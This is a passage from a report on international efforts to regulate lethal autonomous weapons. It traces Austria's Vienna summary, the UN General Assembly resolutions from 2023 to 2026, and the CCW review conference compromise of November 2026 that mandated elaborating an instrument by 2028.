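Austria invited governments to associate themselves with the summary afterwards. The UN report listed the first 20, which included Austria, Belgium, Chile, Costa Rica, Hungary, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Peru and Sri Lanka. By August 2024 the number had risen to 32, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Kmentt gave the latest available figure, 40, at the beginning of 2025.

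The first 20 states did not include the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, India or Israel. Kmentt did not list the 40, but the United States and Russia opposed binding restrictions and are very unlikely to have signed a commitment to work for them.

But the count is a poor measure of support for a treaty. Article 36 reported at the time of the conference that over 110 states had spoken in favour of a binding instrument, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number at 130 in August 2026. Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa all backed negotiations in Vienna but were not among the first 20 to sign. Each government must decide separately whether to sign another government's document and gains little by doing so, which may explain much of the gap.

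### Three weapons under the summary's rule

The cases below are an illustration. The summary itself discusses no particular weapon.

Suppose a pilot steers a drone towards a tank and jamming cuts the radio link 500 metres from it. If the drone keeps following that tank and hits it, a human chose the target, so the summary probably does not apply. But if the drone loses the tank in smoke and looks for another, it is selecting a target by itself.

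A commander can probably foresee well enough what a drone will do if its software recognises only tanks and it searches one square kilometre of open front line, then shuts down after five minutes. Under the Chair's Summary, states would regulate such a drone. With different settings, the same drone might search a town for anything resembling a vehicle. That attack would very likely be unlawful, but the ban would not cover the drone, because it applies to systems that "cannot be used" lawfully and an army could use this one lawfully at the front. The limits would therefore have to come from regulation, and the summary does not specify how large an area or how long a search is acceptable. Austria gave no figures in its UN submission either. The summary also does not specify whether an operator must be able to call off the attack, which is difficult when the communications link has failed.

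A missile-defence battery is easier to classify. Once its crew switches it to automatic, it selects and fires at incoming missiles, so it meets the summary's definition of an autonomous weapon. Its targets are objects and its crew can know the airspace it covers, so it belongs among the weapons to regulate. Several states told the UN that such systems should not count as lethal autonomous weapons because they are defensive and their algorithms are deterministic. The American definition, by contrast, is meant to include the Aegis and Phalanx systems, which defend ships. The summary does not exempt missile-defence systems, and one reason to keep some rules for them is that Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq after mistaking them for missiles.

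The third weapon searches an area for people carrying rifles and attacks them. If it cannot recognise a soldier who is surrendering or wounded, the legal part of the rule may be enough to prohibit it anywhere it might encounter one. Even if engineers solved that problem, the ICRC would still ban the weapon, as would Kiribati, which endorsed the summary and also asked for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The prohibitions that the United States quoted would not ban it, provided it can tell combatants from civilians and a commander remains responsible. Whether the rule prohibits the weapon would then depend on whether it is "ethically unacceptable", which the summary does not resolve.

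### The General Assembly or the CCW

Klare reports that most participants in Vienna appeared to favour leaving the CCW and pursuing a treaty, preferably through the General Assembly. A majority there can vote to start negotiations, though it cannot make any state join the resulting treaty. Anthony Aguirre called the CCW "a dead end" because of its consensus rule. Human Rights Watch also preferred the Assembly, which it considered more inclusive and better able to consider issues beyond humanitarian law.

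According to Klare, the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada, Italy and Turkey indicated that the CCW remained the most appropriate forum. In its written submission, the United States called the expert group "uniquely suitable" because it works by consensus and delegations routinely include military, technical and legal specialists. It added that efforts that left out interested states or dropped consensus might lead to "fragmentation and divergent approaches".

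Japan told the UN that future talks should produce "not legally binding provisions, but rather effective rules", and that consensus was the key to making rules effective. In a separate statement, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs stressed that states with high technological capabilities had to take part. China also supported the CCW and the consensus principle in its submission.

But some states that preferred the CCW still supported a treaty. Klare lists Chile among the states that shared Aguirre's view, yet Chile's submission called the CCW the most appropriate framework and supported a new protocol there. Bulgaria was ready to negotiate such a protocol, and Kiribati would accept either forum. Of the 58 submissions that Automated Decision Research reviewed, 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument and 27 regarded the CCW as the preferable forum or an appropriate one. These add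 up to 62, so at least four submissions did both.

In response to the demand for universal participation, Kmentt argued that a government that refuses rules until every rival accepts them is tolerating weapons it believes would violate humanitarian law. He called insistence on universal consensus "disingenuous", because it lets states appear committed to diplomacy while they blame others for the delay. That seems too harsh on a country like Japan, which has reason to care what its neighbours build. The United States weakened its own warning about fragmentation by promoting the Political Declaration outside the expert group.

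## The treaty effort at the United Nations, 2022 to 2026

With the CCW talks deadlocked, Austria began to gather support in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2022 it delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons on behalf of 70 states. In March 2023 the leaders of 22 Ibero-American countries cited the statement in a communiqué that called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. Joining a statement commits a government to little, and the Assembly did not vote on this one, but it gave Austria a base of support for a resolution.

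### Resolution 78/241

Austria introduced the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons a year later. The First Committee, where every member state has a seat, approved the text on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions.

People often confuse the two results. Twenty-six states did not vote in December, so the lower figure does not necessarily show a loss of support. One of the 26, Sierra Leone, hosted a regional conference on the subject soon afterwards. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, according to the United Nations roll call, while China, Iran, Israel and Turkey abstained. The United States, Britain and Japan voted in favour.

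The General Assembly asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views on the problems these weapons raise and on the role of humans in the use of force. It also asked him to invite views from the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry, and to report at the next session. The resolution did not mention a treaty, which helps explain why governments that did not want one could vote yes.

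Russia nevertheless told the committee that the text sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). This claim is hard to reconcile with the wording, since the Assembly wanted states to address the problem "in particular through" the expert group in Geneva. Russia had more reason to worry about the next session, because the resolution also put autonomous weapons on that session's agenda, and Austria's supporters could then make stronger demands.

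### The Secretary-General's report and the 2026 deadline

Guterres released his report on 6 August 2024. According to *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024), it drew on the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations. Most of the report summarises these views without counting them, describing "many States" as supporting the two-tier approach and "several" as considering existing humanitarian law sufficient. Stop Killer Robots counted the submissions and found that 47 of the 58 from states or groups of states supported some form of prohibition or regulation. It classed China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States as opposed to a treaty or undecided.

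In his conclusions, Guterres called on states to conclude a binding two-tier treaty by 2026 and described the autonomous targeting of humans as "a moral line that must not be crossed". He urged the CCW parties to complete the expert group's work, encouraged the Assembly to stay involved, and suggested informal consultations, but did not choose a forum for the treaty.

Guterres had first set the 2026 deadline in July 2023, in a policy paper called *A New Agenda for Peace*. He and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, repeated it in a joint appeal that October. Austria seems to have taken it up in April 2024, when it cited their appeal in the Chair's Summary. Reports of Schallenberg's speech the day before quote him calling the matter urgent but don't quote him naming a year, so it is safer to say that Austria endorsed the deadline under Schallenberg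 than that he set it.

The 2026 deadline for a treaty was tight from the start. In November 2023 the CCW parties gave their experts until the review conference in late 2026 to formulate elements of an instrument. States could have finished a treaty by then only if the experts had reported early or if governments had negotiated somewhere else. The Associated Press later reported, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, but his own report shows that he wanted states to conclude them by then.

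### The resolutions of 2024, 2025 and 2026

Klare and Liang report that the Geneva experts agreed on very little in August 2024, and that many delegations responded by supporting work on a binding instrument in the General Assembly. Brazil said that the consensus procedure should not be an excuse for delay. That autumn Austria put forward a second resolution with 27 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

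This text, resolution 79/62, mandated consultations in New York. They were the first talks on the subject to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Governments met there in May 2025 to exchange views but had no power to start negotiations. Schallenberg had left office on 3 March, so Austria's diplomacy from this point on took place under his successor, Beate Meinl-Reisinger.

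Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the 2024 resolution. India moved from opposing to abstaining. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine also abstained, although all six had voted yes a year earlier. Each borders Russia, Belarus or Ukraine, and the war in Ukraine is the most likely reason they changed their votes. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* lists the same opponents and abstainers for the final vote.

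In 2025 the Assembly moved closer to asking for a treaty. In resolution 80/57 it called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations". Five states opposed the resolution at the committee stage, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The First Committee went further on 29 October 2026, when it called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that five states opposed the call: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty.

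The votes below are in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Votes reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | United Nations |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Human Rights Watch, University of Padova Human Rights Centre |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Stop Killer Robots, United Nations |
| 2026 text | 163–5–9 | separate, later vote | Løvold |

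The United States voted yes in 2023 and neither opposed nor abstained in 2024, but by October 2026 it was voting no. It probably switched in November 2025, during the first year of President Trump's second term, when the number of opponents in the committee rose from three to five.

Support hardly fell as the demands grew. But the 2025 and 2026 texts both left negotiations to the CCW, where Russia or the United States could block them alone. The texts also called for "an instrument", which could mean a treaty or a voluntary document. A state could therefore vote yes without promising to support a binding treaty or to negotiate one in the Assembly.

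### Three routes to a treaty

A treaty within the CCW would be a sixth protocol. States adopted the fifth, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. The United States and Russia could avoid being bound by a new protocol by declining to join it, but their veto also lets them stop other states from setting a standard under the convention's name.

In the General Assembly, a majority can open negotiations. It did so in 2016 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted the text in July 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at the final negotiating conference in March 2013. The treaty's supporters then took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The Arms Trade Treaty may be the better model for autonomous weapons,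 because countries that make the weapons would help write the rules but could not prevent a vote on them.

Schallenberg's models, the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, came from groups of willing states. In May 1996 the CCW parties agreed only to restrict landmines. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft, and 122 states signed in December 1997. The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, came about in a similar way. A CCW review conference failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006, Norway began separate talks in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

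Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, estimates that 15 months is enough time to negotiate such an agreement. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, quotes her estimate. The cluster munitions treaty also took 15 months to get from Norway's first meeting to the Dublin text.

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated quickly partly because they left out the governments most likely to object. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. Willing states could probably write a treaty on autonomous weapons just as quickly, but it would do less to restrain the armies with the most advanced systems than a treaty their governments had joined. Austria kept seeking an agreement through the CCW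 into 2026.

### The experts' elements of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the Geneva expert group adopted by consensus its report, which included a set of elements for an instrument. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari called it a significant diplomatic breakthrough but found that the definition left important questions open.

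The experts defined a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "integrated" or "functionally integrated". Sari explains the difference using the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the older wording.

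The new wording makes this less certain. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a separate program may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari points out that equipment that is not a weapon might count as part of one simply because it could contribute to an attack. States might have to include it in their legal reviews of new weapons. The group's chair maintained that the change did not alter the meaning.

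The reference to loss of life also separates this definition from Austria's, which leaves out the word "lethal". Read literally, the experts' definition may not cover a weapon that can only injure people or destroy unmanned equipment. Whether it covers missile-defence guns is debatable, since they target missiles but can also bring down a crewed aircraft.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the group's report does not fully reflect its progress but gives states a sufficient foundation for negotiations. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. A year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

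### The seven-state proposal

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed in October 2026 that the CCW begin negotiating a protocol. A group open to all parties would meet in Geneva for three sessions in 2027, 25 days in total, and deliver a draft to that year's annual meeting. The seven states asked negotiators to build on the experts' elements (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). They did not list the weapons they wanted to prohibit. By then Austria had in practice given up on concluding a treaty in 2026.

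On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, proposed a slower timetable. His draft mandate provided for 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. It added only five days of talks but gave governments a year longer to settle their differences. Schialer still called the intended result a "draft protocol", which would have decided its legal form in advance.

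The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions leading to voluntary guidelines. At the conference, the United States proposed a five-year window for discussing them, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The Red Cross wanted states to draft binding rules within one year, and Guterres and Pope Leo XIV supported that.

### The compromise of 21 November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia delayed it on the first day by objecting to the agenda. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, while about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this majority lost its mandate.

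By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" was now an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol". On Friday afternoon someone suggested a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone could explain the term, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols.

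The majority then made concessions in stages. The "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft would have had delegates "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

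The parties adopted the result before dawn on Saturday. They agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, and left open whether it would be legally binding.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while American delegates sought a consensus text. The two accounts are compatible because the United States could oppose a binding treaty and still want the conference to end with an agreement. The Guardian also listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Germany's position is surprising because it had supported treaty negotiations in Vienna in 2024.

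On the last day of the conference, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair after the parties had excluded several non-member countries from the negotiations. An Assembly process would have included those countries.

### Competing verdicts

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people might see the glass as half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, called it a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Negotiators told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function.

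Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the Red Cross regretted the outcome and renewed its appeal for a treaty. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Løvold concluded that governments serious about protecting people would have to act outside the CCW.

The optimists have a point about the change in the mandate. Since 2023 the experts had been allowed to formulate only "elements of an instrument", but states are now supposed to produce the instrument itself by 2028. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that Thöni told AFP the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. This is essentially the two-tier approach.

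But Thöni was describing what he expected, and delegates had removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the text only hours earlier. Russia had fought hard over those words, so it is unlikely to accept the same content easily in 2027. Even if the drafters agree on strong rules, the parties would still need consensus at a later meeting to adopt them as a binding protocol.
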